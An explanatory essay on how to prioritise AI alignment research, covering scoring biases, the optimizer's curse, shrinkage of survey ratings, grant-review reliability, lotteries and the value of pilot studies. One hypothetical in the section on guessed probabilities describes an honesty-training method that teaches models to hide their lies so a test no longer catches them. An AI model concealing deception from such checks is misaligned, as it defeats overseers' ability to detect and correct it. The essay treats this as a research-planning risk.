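A halo effect occurs when a general impression of something affects how people judge its separate qualities. A researcher who loves interpretability may rate it as more important, easier and more neglected than it is. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt discuss a related bias, in which feelings for or against an option influence judgements about it. In studies of technologies and other hazards, people who see large benefits tend to see small risks, and people who see large risks tend to see small benefits. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also describe people adjusting scores or weights to favour an option they already prefer, but say the evidence for this is only anecdotal.

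A halo effect inflates a project's total more when scores are multiplied than when they are added. If a project deserves 3 out of 5 on each of three criteria, its product is 27 and its sum is 9. A halo that adds one point to each score more than doubles the product, to 64, but raises the sum by only a third, to 12.

Researchers can counter these errors by describing options in neutral language, asking the same question in more than one way, and using raters with different views. It may also help to rate every project on one criterion before starting on the next, so that a project's strong first score is less likely to influence its other scores.

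Some projects are better on every criterion, so uniformly high scores don't prove a halo effect. But a rater who judges each criterion separately will usually give some uneven scores. Critch, for example, gave accountability 8 out of 10 for helpfulness but only 3 for educational value. Across Critch's ten research areas, the correlation between the two scores is only 0.11, so a halo effect probably didn't produce both.

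### One table, four winners

The rankings below combine Critch's scores for helpfulness, educational value and neglect, but the rankings are not Critch's own. Where the table gives weights, they are for those three scores in that order, and the neglect scores are the 2020 ones.

| How to combine the scores | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Product, 2020 neglect | Interpretability (288) | Computational social choice (245) |
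| Product, 2030 neglect | Computational social choice (196) | Agent foundations (168) |
| Weights of 20/40/40 | Agent foundations (7.0) | Interpretability (6.4) |
| Weights of 50/10/40 | Accountability (7.1) | Interpretability (7.0) |
| Weights of 30/60/10 | Computational social choice (6.8) | Interpretability (6.6) |

With the 2020 scores, interpretability's product is 8 × 6 × 6 = 288. With the 2030 scores it is 8 × 6 × 2 = 96, and interpretability falls to fifth, behind human-robot interaction (126), accountability (120) and the two areas in the table. There is a reasonable case for either year, since a researcher who could start at once in 2020 would care about neglect then, while a student who needed several years of training would care more about neglect later.

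The whole drop comes from one forecast, Critch's prediction that interpretability's neglect score would be 2 in 2030. If he had predicted 5, interpretability would have scored 240 and stayed first.

Each of these sets of weights is plausible. A newcomer who mainly wants to learn could choose 30/60/10, and an experienced researcher with little left to learn could choose 50/10/40. The biases described above can easily move a weight by 10 or 20 percentage points, which is sometimes enough to change which area scores highest. Before trusting the top score, a researcher should work out how much the weights would have to change for another area to overtake it.

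### Criteria nobody wrote down

Removing a criterion can affect the ranking as much as changing its weight. If someone drops educational value from Critch's table and multiplies helpfulness by 2020 neglect, accountability rises from joint fourth to first, with a score of 56 to interpretability's 48. The three standard criteria also leave out what the researcher will learn.

People are bad at noticing such gaps. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite experiments in which people overlooked objectives that mattered to them. Showing people broad categories and challenging them to think of more objectives produced fuller lists. It can also help to imagine a perfect project and a terrible one and ask how they differ, or to consider the choice from someone else's position.

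People seldom give a criterion a weight of zero. In the cases that Marttunen and colleagues studied, only 142 of 2,944 weights were zero, and about three quarters of those came from three cases. This weakens Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's view that a long first list of criteria does little harm because people can always give a criterion zero weight. It is probably safer to make a long list, then remove the minor criteria before anyone sets weights.

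Critch's reasons for the helpfulness scores include a benefit most rubrics would leave out. Critch expects technical research to help prevent extinction mainly by preparing for "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure for AI to have certain effects or avoid others. Companies can call a demand unrealistic if the technique for meeting it is ten years away, but this is harder if researchers have already published one. Critch thinks fairness research has made AI easier to govern in this way. A rater who considered only whether that research makes a model safer could easily score it lower.

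The most serious omission is the chance that a project does harm. Suppose a project has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 15 units of harm, perhaps because it helps companies deploy a dangerous model sooner. On average it does 2.5 units of good. A rater who considers only success will score it 10 and prefer it to a harmless project that does 4 units of good.

A fourth column for safety only partly solves this. Suppose raters score each project from 1 (likely to do serious harm) to 5 (almost certainly harmless) and multiply that by the other three ratings. A dangerous project with a 5 on everything else gets 125, while a harmless project with a 2 on everything else gets 40. The dangerous project ranks higher because a low safety rating reduces the product but can't make it negative.

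The exact version of the framework handles harm better than ratings from 1 to 5 do, because it allows the good done for each percentage point of the problem solved to be negative. High tractability and neglectedness then make the result worse, as they should, because a harmful project does more damage when progress is easy.

Researchers could instead estimate the probability and size of the harm separately, then subtract the expected harm from the expected benefit. They could also exclude risky projects before scoring anything, as Hendrycks and Woodside tried to do by listing only areas that don't make AI more capable in general. This is simpler, but it can rule out a project with a small risk and a very large benefit. With either approach, people who like a project will probably underestimate its risks, so somebody who doubts it should estimate the harm.

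### When crude weights are good enough

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that exact weights often matter little. In tasks such as predicting students' performance, adding up the relevant measures with equal weights often gave better predictions than experts' intuition. Experts could usually say which measures mattered and whether a high value was good or bad, but they were less reliable at combining the measures. Marttunen and colleagues point to later evidence that simple models can match or beat complex ones in certain situations.

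Equal weights work well when the criteria correlate positively, because an option that is good on one is then usually good on the others. Suppose two criteria have the same spread of scores and a correlation of r. One person gives them weights of w and 1 − w, and another weights them equally. The correlation between the two people's totals is

√((1 + r) ÷ 2) ÷ √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)r).

One person might weight two standardized criteria 0.8 and 0.2, while another weights them equally. If the correlation between the criteria is 0.5, the correlation between the two people's totals is 0.94. They rank the problems almost the same way despite their different weights, so a drift toward equal weights does little harm. If the correlation between the criteria is −0.65, the correlation between the totals is only 0.61.

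In Critch's table, helpfulness and 2020 neglect have a correlation of 0.50 across all ten areas, but −0.65 among the four areas that can come first under some set of weights. Negative correlations are common in shortlists. Once a researcher has dropped every option that another one beats on all criteria, each remaining option beats any other on at least one criterion, so a high score on one tends to come with a low score on another. Equal weights are therefore reasonable for narrowing ten areas to four, but poor for choosing among the four.

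Dawes could also compare predictions with what eventually happened to the students. Alignment researchers have no record of outcomes for research directions, so they can't check whether equal weights beat their own intuition. They may not even know whether a criterion should raise or lower a project's score. Tractability, for example, is an advantage only if the project does more good than harm.

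## Does the top-ranked problem deserve its place?

People tend to overrate the top option in a ranking, even when their weights are sensible and they have no bias. Suppose a researcher estimates how much good each of ten projects would do, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Across all ten projects, the errors roughly cancel out. But the researcher picks the project with the highest estimate, and overestimated projects are more likely to rank first. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and argued that decision analysts didn't take it seriously enough.

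The overestimate is easiest to calculate if all the projects have the same true value and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one point. The project with the most favorable error then ranks first. On average, its score is 0.85 points too high with three projects, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred.

Luck matters less when the projects differ in true value. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values. With gaps of one standard deviation of the error, the best option ranked first 73% of the time, and the winner's estimate was 0.54 too high on average. With gaps of two standard deviations, the figures were 92% and 0.21. These overestimates come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05.

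In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal ran a similar simulation of ranking charities ten thousand times. The top-ranked charity typically looked about 25% better than it was. In one run, it seemed to save 50 more lives than the truly best charity but actually saved about 20 fewer.

The curse also biases choices towards the options people know least about. Suppose the true values of research projects vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher compares ten established projects, whose estimates have errors of about 0.5, with ten speculative ones, whose estimates have errors of about 2. On average, the highest estimate is 6.7 among the established projects and 8.4 among the speculative ones. But the true values of those top projects average 6.4 for the established one and 5.7 for the speculative one. A researcher who trusts the raw estimates will usually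 choose the speculative project and will do worse on average.

### A first place based on three ratings

Forecasting which new abilities larger models will gain came first in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. Its importance averaged 5.00 because all three people who rated it gave the highest answer. If one of them had answered 4, the area's promise (importance times tractability) would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.8, putting it third. An answer of 3 would have lowered its promise to 18.4, putting it sixth. Because the scale stops at 5, any error in the average must be an overestimate.

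Averages of a few ratings are often extreme. Eight of the 76 ranked areas had just three importance ratings. Three of those areas averaged 4.67 or more, and the other five averaged 2.67 or less. The 14 areas with at least ten ratings all averaged between 2.90 and 4.38. Some of this contrast is probably real. The five low-scoring areas all concern theory about how neural networks learn or what they can do, and the same few people may have rated several of them. But small samples tend to produce this pattern even when the areas are similar in importance.

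### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods, which combine it with what people would have expected beforehand. They describe this as "disciplined skepticism". For an average of several ratings, the adjusted score is

m + B(x − m), where B = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n).

Here x is the average rating, m is the score expected before any ratings, and n is the number of raters. The true scores of different areas have a standard deviation of τ, and different people's ratings of the same area have a standard deviation of σ. B is the share of the variation in averages that reflects real differences between areas. It is close to 1 when there are many raters, so the average hardly moves, but small when there are few, so the score moves most of the way back to m. This is why statisticians call the method shrinkage.

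The survey doesn't provide σ for a typical area, because O'Brien and colleagues published the variance between raters only for the 15 areas where respondents agreed or disagreed most. Those variances range from 0.29 to 2.95 for importance, so a standard deviation of 1 is a reasonable assumption for a typical area. The 76 importance averages have a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.66. If σ is 1, differences between raters alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.43 in these averages, which leaves about 0.5 for real differences between areas.

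With these figures, the top area's B is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1/3) = 0.43, and its estimated importance falls from 5.00 to 3.8 + 0.43 × 1.2 = 4.31. Work on detecting hidden abilities in models averaged 4.38 from 16 raters. Its B is 0.8, so its estimate falls only to 4.26, and the top area's lead over it shrinks from 0.62 to 0.05.

Estimating the expected score and the spread from the list itself is a simple form of hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis. A paper published a year later did too, and overlapped a good deal with theirs, according to a blog post, also called *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), by one of its authors. The later paper has been cited only three times in 20 years, which the blog post's author attributes partly to its dull title.

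The table below also shrinks tractability, using its mean of 3.5 and the same two standard deviations, and then multiplies the two scores again.

| Area | Published promise | Shrunk importance | Shrunk tractability | New promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 19.70 (4th) | 4.40 | 4.00 | 17.6 (1st) |
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 18.59 (6th) | 4.26 | 4.10 | 17.5 (2nd) |
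| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 21.25 (1st) | 4.31 | 3.88 | 16.7 (3rd) |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 (3rd) | 4.28 | 3.88 | 16.6 (4th) |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 17.40 (14th) | 4.07 | 4.05 | 16.5 (5th) |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 20.22 (2nd) | 4.17 | 3.86 | 16.1 (8th) |

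Monitoring agents ranks first because nine people rated it. Evaluation methodology, which has 14 or 15 ratings on each criterion, rises from 14th to 5th even though no one's opinion of it improved.

The new order depends partly on the assumptions. Raters of agent monitoring agreed unusually closely on its importance, with a variance of 0.50. If a larger sample of raters for the top area would have agreed as closely, the two areas would tie on importance at about 4.5, but monitoring would still have the higher promise. Tractability averages vary less than importance averages, so the real spread in tractability may be smaller, but halving it leaves the same three areas on top in the same order.

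The new leads are all too small to trust. On these assumptions, the promise of monitoring agents has a standard deviation of about 1.65, more than its lead over the ninth-placed area. The survey gives good reason to think monitoring agents is more promising than the theory of loss landscapes, which came last, but little reason to prefer it to the other areas near the top.

### When shrinkage changes the choice

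If every area has the same number of raters, the same spread between raters and the same expected score, shrinkage moves every score on a single criterion the same fraction of the way toward the same point, so the order can't change. The order can change only when some estimates are more precise than others, or when people had reason to expect higher scores in some areas than in others.

Shrinkage can change a decision even when it doesn't change the ranking. Suppose a colleague rates ten new ideas and the highest rating is a 5. With one rater, B is 0.2, so the 5 shrinks to about 4.0. A researcher whose current project is reliably worth 4.3 should stay with it, even though the top-rated idea is probably the best of the ten.

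People can disagree about the expected score. Someone who thinks forecasting new abilities mostly helps companies build stronger models might have expected it to score 3.2 for importance, and would shrink the three perfect ratings to 3.97. That could be a sensible use of background knowledge or a way of marking down a topic they already disliked. People should therefore choose the expected scores before they see the ratings, and explain why they expect more from one area than another.

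Shrinkage also assumes that raters make independent errors. Survey respondents rated areas within their own expertise, and O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether these respondents favoured their own work. If all 16 people who rated the detection of hidden abilities overrated it for the same reason, their average would be just as wrong as one person's, but the formula would still treat it as very reliable.

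### How well reviewers agree

Grant review provides much larger samples of experts scoring research before it happens. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers followed the NIH's procedure to judge 25 applications. Reviewers of the same application showed no agreement in either their scores or their written comments. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

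According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH eventually funded all of these applications, some at once and others after revision. Reviewers will naturally disagree more about how to rank good proposals than about how to rank a mixture of good and bad ones. But this probably explains only part of the disagreement, because agreement was also low when 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded.

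Discussion can make a group more confident without making its ranking more reliable. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) presents an earlier experiment with several review panels. The experiment measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels, so a different panel would have reached a different view.

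Something similar happened with AI safety proposals. In Baig and colleagues' study, four researchers scored each proposal and discussed it in pairs. Across the full data, researchers in different pairs agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after it, about what chance would give. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. The final test used only confident judgements. Among confident judgements about proposals on different questions, agreement was 64% overall and 79% when the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. Even a single researcher's scores may therefore be useful for detecting large differences between proposals.

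Some funders get better agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement between expert reviewers of applications to a European Union fellowship programme, before and after they met. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and reports average reliability ranging from 0.50 to 0.65. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves, and 0.75 is a common standard for "good". Choosing different reviewers would probably not help much. Stable differences between strict and lenient reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and subject specialists disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

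According to Hesselberg and colleagues, earlier studies put the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.17 to 0.37, so reaching 0.75 would take 6 to 15 reviewers per application. The figures above for O'Brien's survey imply a reliability of 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.20 for one rater, which is within this range. At that level, reaching 0.75 takes 12 raters, and only six of the 76 areas had that many importance ratings.

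### Whether good scores predict good results

Even noisy scores might predict which research turns out well. In a 2015 paper, Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants from the same year and field and controlled for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications.

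In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%, because the NIH now rarely funds anything below that. Within this group, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half, a grant from the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a random draw. Among grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations at all.

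These two findings conflict less than they seem to. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% drop is about 44 citations, less than a tenth of that standard deviation, and a relationship this weak explains less than 1% of the variation. An agency that makes thousands of grants can benefit from such a small average difference, but it is little help to someone choosing between two good projects.

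Both papers cover only research that the NIH funded, so neither can show how the rejected proposals would have done. They also measure success mainly by publications and citations, not by practical benefit.

Reviewers can make consistent errors as well as random ones. When 142 faculty members at a medical research university assessed 150 grant proposals, an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's ranking by 4.5 percentile points. Adding more reviewers who react to novelty the same way wouldn't correct this.

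### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

Researchers can test judgement more directly when a task has a score that everyone accepts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses eight such machine-learning research tasks. A person or an AI model designed experiments one after another and interpreted the results. The same AI agent always wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single graphics processor. At least two of the 24 human experts tried each task, and the best human attempt set the standard.

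Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, it was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much to reach the same score. A typical expert would probably have been easier to beat, because the human result was the best of several attempts, picked after seeing the scores, which selects for luck as well as skill. The model's result is an average over repeated attempts.

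The strongest human experts guarded against the optimizer's curse. They first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake a lucky run for a better method.

But in every TasteVal task, somebody had already chosen the problem, and participants could see within minutes, from a reliable score, whether an idea had worked. This is what *TastyBench* calls tactical taste, and Jaffe and Sherburn say they don't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. A researcher choosing an alignment problem has to decide which score would be worth improving.

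Jaffe and Sherburn took away part of this help in modified versions of four tasks, where the models didn't know how the scoring worked and got no scores along the way. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the models because the experts had worked with scores. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that it expected to resemble the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a good proxy therefore seems to be a separate skill from improving a score that someone else supplies. A choice between alignment directions also lacks the checkable correct answer that even these harder versions had.

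Models have done worse at choosing which research to do. Baig and colleagues tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Opus 5 did no better than chance, although in TasteVal, when it could see its scores, it was about as efficient as the best human experts on those four tasks. The models may have poor judgement about which research matters, but they were scored against researchers' preferences, so a model would also have lost marks for correctly disagreeing.

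### Drawing lots

When review is too noisy to rank the best proposals, a funder can use a partial lottery, also called a modified lottery, in which reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder chooses among the rest at random. Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH reviewers could identify the top 20% of proposals and leave the choice among them to chance or to the agency's priorities, which would also save reviewers' time. They noted that New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. Pier and her co-authors also recommended a modified lottery, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*.

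The first stage relies on reviewers to rule out weak proposals, which is what they do best. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Their scores differed more for the poorer applications, but this mattered little because "fair" and "deficient" both meant no funding.

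A random draw wastes whatever information the scores contain. Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores in the top 2% received significantly more citations than the others, so a funder might support those outright and choose among the rest at random. But the loss from a random draw can be small. Nine areas in O'Brien's survey have a promise above 16 after shrinkage, with an average of 16.6. Under the assumptions above, a funder who chose one of the nine at random would expect about 5% less promise than one who always chose the top area.

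A lottery can prevent reviewers' prejudices from deciding which finalist wins, but it can't bring back a proposal they wrongly rejected in the first stage. Seven of the nine areas involve evaluation or monitoring. If the survey's definitions or respondents favoured that kind of work, a draw among the nine would too.

An individual researcher can usually break the tie better by considering their own skills, who could supervise the work, and which models they can use. The survey averages don't include these factors, which can differ a great deal between areas with almost the same score. If two projects still look equal after that, the researcher loses very little by choosing at random.

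## When is it worth finding out more before committing?

Researchers who can't choose between two projects by scoring them can sometimes run a short test first. Whether the test is worth the time depends on its value of information, which they can calculate if they are willing to assign numbers to their options.

### Perfect and imperfect information

Suppose a team must choose between two research directions. Direction A will certainly do 10 units of good. Direction B has a 30% chance of doing 30 units and otherwise does nothing, so it is worth 9 on average. If the team must choose today, it should take A.

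Now suppose somebody could tell the team in advance whether B will work. In 30% of cases the team would take B and get 30 units, and in the other 70% it would take A and get 10. The average is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16, which is 6 more than the team gets by choosing blind. This difference is the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI = E[maxₐ u(a, s)] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

Here u(a, s) is the amount of good that choice a does if the facts are s, and E is the average over everything that might be true. In the first term the team chooses after learning the facts, and in the second it chooses before. No pilot study is perfect, so the figure is an upper limit on what one can be worth. If the resources for a study of B would do more than 6 units of good elsewhere, the team shouldn't run the study, however accurate it is.

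For an imperfect pilot, the team chooses after seeing a result y instead of the facts:

EVI = E[maxₐ E(u(a, s) | y)] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

Suppose a pilot gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not B works. The team will get a correct encouraging result 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the time and a false one 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of the time. After an encouraging result, B's chance of working is 24 ÷ 38, or 63%, and its expected value is about 19, so the team takes B. After a discouraging result, the chance is only 10% and the team takes A. On average the team gets 0.24 × 30 + 0.62 × 10 = 13.4, which is 3.4 more than it would get by taking A without a pilot. If its output is proportional to the time it has left, it could spend a quarter of its time on the pilot and still do about as well as by starting on A immediately.

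Less accurate pilots are worth much less.

| How often the pilot is right | B's chance of working after an encouraging result | Value of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 6 |
| 80% | 63% | 3.4 |
| 55% | 34% | 0.15 |
| 52% | 32% | 0 |

B is better than A only if its chance of working is above one in three. The 52% pilot gives the team some information about B, but even an encouraging result leaves that chance below one in three, so the team chooses A either way.

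### Why a little information can be worth nothing

In this example, a pilot must be right more than about 54% of the time to be worth anything. Above that, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.13 units. Similarly, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that in a broad class of decisions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* points out that because free information can't make a decision worse on average, its marginal value must rise over some range unless the information is useless.

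A pilot with 55% accuracy is worth 0.15, but two with independent errors are worth 0.40 together, because the team can wait until both are encouraging before it switches to B. A researcher who assesses small tests one at a time may therefore reject them all, even though a series would be worthwhile. Still, the team would need about 70 of these independent pilots to match one that is right 80% of the time.

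Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains the result by noting that each option is best over a range of beliefs, so someone well inside that range can learn a little without changing which option is best. Weak tests are therefore most useful when two options are nearly tied. If B's chance of working were exactly one in three, the team would have no reason to prefer either direction, and even the 52% pilot would be worth 0.27.

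But a small amount of information doesn't have to mean a small change in belief. Whitmeyer measures the amount by how far a test moves beliefs on average, and finds that the first bit of information always has some value if the chooser picks the most useful test of a given size. If the chooser gets the least useful test instead, the first bit is almost always worthless. Radner and Stiglitz had said that the answer depends on how one measures information. Chade and Schlee (2002), in *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, extended their result beyond the original assumption of finitely many possible facts and test results. De Lara and Gilotte, in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a sufficient condition for the result that depends only on the test and not on what the chooser wants.

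Researchers can benefit from looking for tests that could occasionally be decisive. For example, if B works, a quick experiment might have a 10% chance of proving it. The experiment finds nothing 97% of the time, which lowers B's chance of working only from 30% to 28%. In the other 3% of cases, the team gains 20 units by switching to B, so the experiment is worth 0.6 units, four times as much as the 55% pilot.

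### Which part to test first

Most projects have several parts that all have to work. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, advises starting with the part that is most informative per unit of time. Steinhardt used to begin with the easy parts, and often hit an obstacle in the hard part that made the earlier work useless. After more than a year of little progress, Steinhardt switched to this approach and finished a project every four months on average, though other changes also helped.

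Researchers should start with the part that may fail quickly, which isn't always the part that takes the most work. For example, a short step that nobody has tried may fail within the hour, so it should come before a calculation that will take days but probably succeed because the researcher has done it many times.

In Steinhardt's example, one task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and another takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. If failure shows only at the end of a task, starting with the short task gives a 10% chance that it fails and the long one can be skipped, which saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average. Starting with the long task saves 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes, so the short task should go first. The order would reverse if the long task took only 2 hours, or if the short one had a 95% chance of success.

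It also reverses if failure can show at any moment. Steinhardt then assumes that each task has a constant failure rate,

λ = −ln(p) ÷ t,

where p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes. The short task has a rate of 0.0035 per minute and the long one 0.0038, so the long task should now go first. Its failure is not only likelier but also likely to appear well before the four hours are up.

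In this example, seeing failures early saves over an hour on average, while choosing the right order saves at most six minutes. If failure shows only at the end of a task, the researcher spends an average of 246 minutes with the short task first and 252 with the long task first. If failure can show at any time, the averages are 170 and 169. Order matters more when the tasks are less alike. With a 12-hour task that has a 90% chance of success and a 2-hour task that has a 65% chance, starting with the short one saves 4.2 hours on average and starting with the long one saves 0.2.

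This is probably why Steinhardt recommends a quick check on every part before finishing any of them. Someone who plans to build a large dataset and train a model on it can first download a few thousand examples and read some of them. Another check is to replace a difficult part with a version that uses information it wouldn't normally have, to see how well the rest could work. An alignment team that wants a probe for insecure code could train the probe on the same examples it will be tested on. If the probe still does badly, better training data won't help. If it does well, the team has learned less, because the probe may have memorised the examples.

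### Answers that help with other questions

The calculations so far count only the benefit to the current project, but the answer to one question often helps people guess the answers to others. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2025) presents an economic model of this effect. Questions lie along a line, and the answers follow a random path on which neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. If a question lies beyond all the known answers, the uncertainty about it equals its distance d from the nearest one. If it lies between two known answers a distance X apart, the uncertainty is d(X − d) ÷ X, which is greatest in the middle.

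People act on a guess only if its uncertainty is below some limit q. A new answer beyond the frontier, at a distance of up to 4q, is then worth

V = d − d² ÷ 6q.

When q is 1, an answer at distance 1 is worth 0.83, because people could already guess it fairly well. The value is highest at distance 3, where it reaches 1.5. At distance 6 it falls to 1.15, because the questions in the middle of the gap are still too uncertain to act on.

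In the model, researchers bear the cost of searching and get credit only for the immediate value of what they find. They choose questions too close to existing knowledge and fail too often. A funder can sometimes do better by paying for a "moonshot", a question further away than the one with the highest immediate value. In one of Carnehl and Schneider's examples, the first discovery is at distance 6 and the next researcher fills the gap at 3. By the formula above, the two answers are worth 3.0 together. If the first discovery is at 3, the next researcher goes only as far as 5.1, and the total is 2.9. A researcher filling a gap is also less likely to fail, because there are known answers on both sides.

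In the model, moonshots are worthwhile only if the funder is patient and research costs are moderate. Gans (2026) stresses the importance of these costs in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, because without them a planner would never choose a moonshot. Over three periods with no discounting, steady steps of 3 are worth 9.0 in total, while the best moonshot plan is worth about 8.6. The model therefore gives a reason to count what an answer would do for other people's work, but no general reason to prefer distant questions.

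The same correction applies to pilots. If five teams face the choice between A and B and one publishes the 80% pilot, the result is worth up to 17 units to the five teams combined, but only 3.4 to the team that ran it. That team may well decide the pilot isn't worth its time. Carnehl and Schneider suggest rewarding researchers for the later work they make possible. They point to research consortia in structural biology, whose discoveries are more novel than those of university researchers but have less immediate value.

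### What a failed trial shows

In this model, researchers search where they expect the answer to be, so they miss surprising answers. Later researchers see only the successes of earlier ones, so they make the same choice, search in the same place and fail too. Publishing the failure would help, but Carnehl and Schneider expect researchers who knew about it to mostly move to a different question, because the failure suggests that the answer is complicated.

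People often conclude too much from one failure. Steinhardt notes that someone who tries an approach once has usually tried a tiny fraction of the ways to carry it out. Suppose an approach has a 30% chance of being sound, and that a single attempt at a sound approach succeeds one time in three. After one failed attempt, the chance that the approach is sound is still 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or 22%, which is too high for a researcher to announce that the approach doesn't work. Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, for example, were good evidence against the tool as it was then, but much weaker evidence against trying to understand networks completely.

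Steinhardt recommends finding out why the attempt failed. The failure rules out the whole approach if its cause would defeat every version of the idea, but rules out very little if somebody can work around the cause. Steinhardt once spent months on approaches that were all failing for the same reason, despite having enough data to see this after a couple of weeks. Feeling discouraged doesn't rule an idea out. When pessimistic about an idea, Steinhardt tries to prove that it can't work, and often becomes more optimistic if the proof fails.

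### Guessed probabilities and missing possibilities

The value of a pilot depends on how likely B was to work in the first place, and in alignment that number is usually a guess. If a researcher gives B a one-in-three chance, the 80% pilot is worth 4 units, the most it can be worth at any starting probability. At 10% it is worthless, because B would still look worse than A after an encouraging result. It is also worthless at 70%, because B would still look better than A after a discouraging one. A researcher who already wants to run the pilot, or to skip it, can choose a probability that justifies that decision.

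It is harder to cheat with a range than with a single number. If the pilot costs 1 unit, it is worth running whenever B's chance of working is between 17% and 58%, so the team only has to agree on whether the chance is in that range. Steinhardt similarly sorts tasks into rough bands of probability and admits that the exact figures are made up. The example also shows why a divided team may undervalue a test. If half the team puts B's chance at 10% and the other half at 70%, nobody expects the pilot to change their own mind, even though it is worth 3.2 units at their average estimate of 40%.

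An overlooked possibility can do more damage than a wrong number. Suppose B is a new way of training models to be honest. It has a 30% chance of working, a 60% chance of doing nothing, and a 10% chance of teaching models to hide their lies better, which does 30 units of harm. The pilot is right 80% of the time in the first two cases. In the third it always looks encouraging, because the test no longer catches the lies. The team sees an encouraging result 46% of the time. If it then chooses B, those cases contribute 0.24 × 30 − 0.10 × 30 = 4.2 to its average, which is less than the 4.6 that A would have contributed.

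A team that left out the third possibility would value the pilot at 3.4, but following the pilot's result would leave it 0.4 worse off than choosing A without a test, even if the pilot took no resources. The rule that free information can't hurt holds only for someone who interprets the information correctly. Before the pilot starts, the team could ask a critic of B to list the ways B might fail and still produce a good pilot result, then add a measurement that would distinguish those failures from real success. This won't catch every failure, but it should catch those that someone outside the team has already thought of.

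### Measuring how hard alignment is

Some people in the field argue that the most valuable thing to find out is how hard alignment is. One way to express the difficulty is to take the time it would take to build AGI if everyone waited until they were more than 95% confident that it was safe, and divide it by the time it will take as things stand. People who think alignment is trivial imply a ratio near 1, while some researchers at MIRI have thought it could easily be 2 or more. *How difficult is AI alignment* reports no consensus, and notes that people have to decide which techniques are safe without knowing how hard alignment is.

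Some people argue that the difficulty of alignment affects almost every other choice. If alignment is easy, companies can continue roughly as they are and researchers can improve existing methods. If it is very hard, improving those methods may only delay a disaster, and the priority should be an international agreement to stop. Finding out how hard alignment is could also be much easier than solving it. People who hold this view want researchers to turn their intuitions about difficulty into predictions they can test on today's systems, especially ones on which optimists and pessimists disagree.

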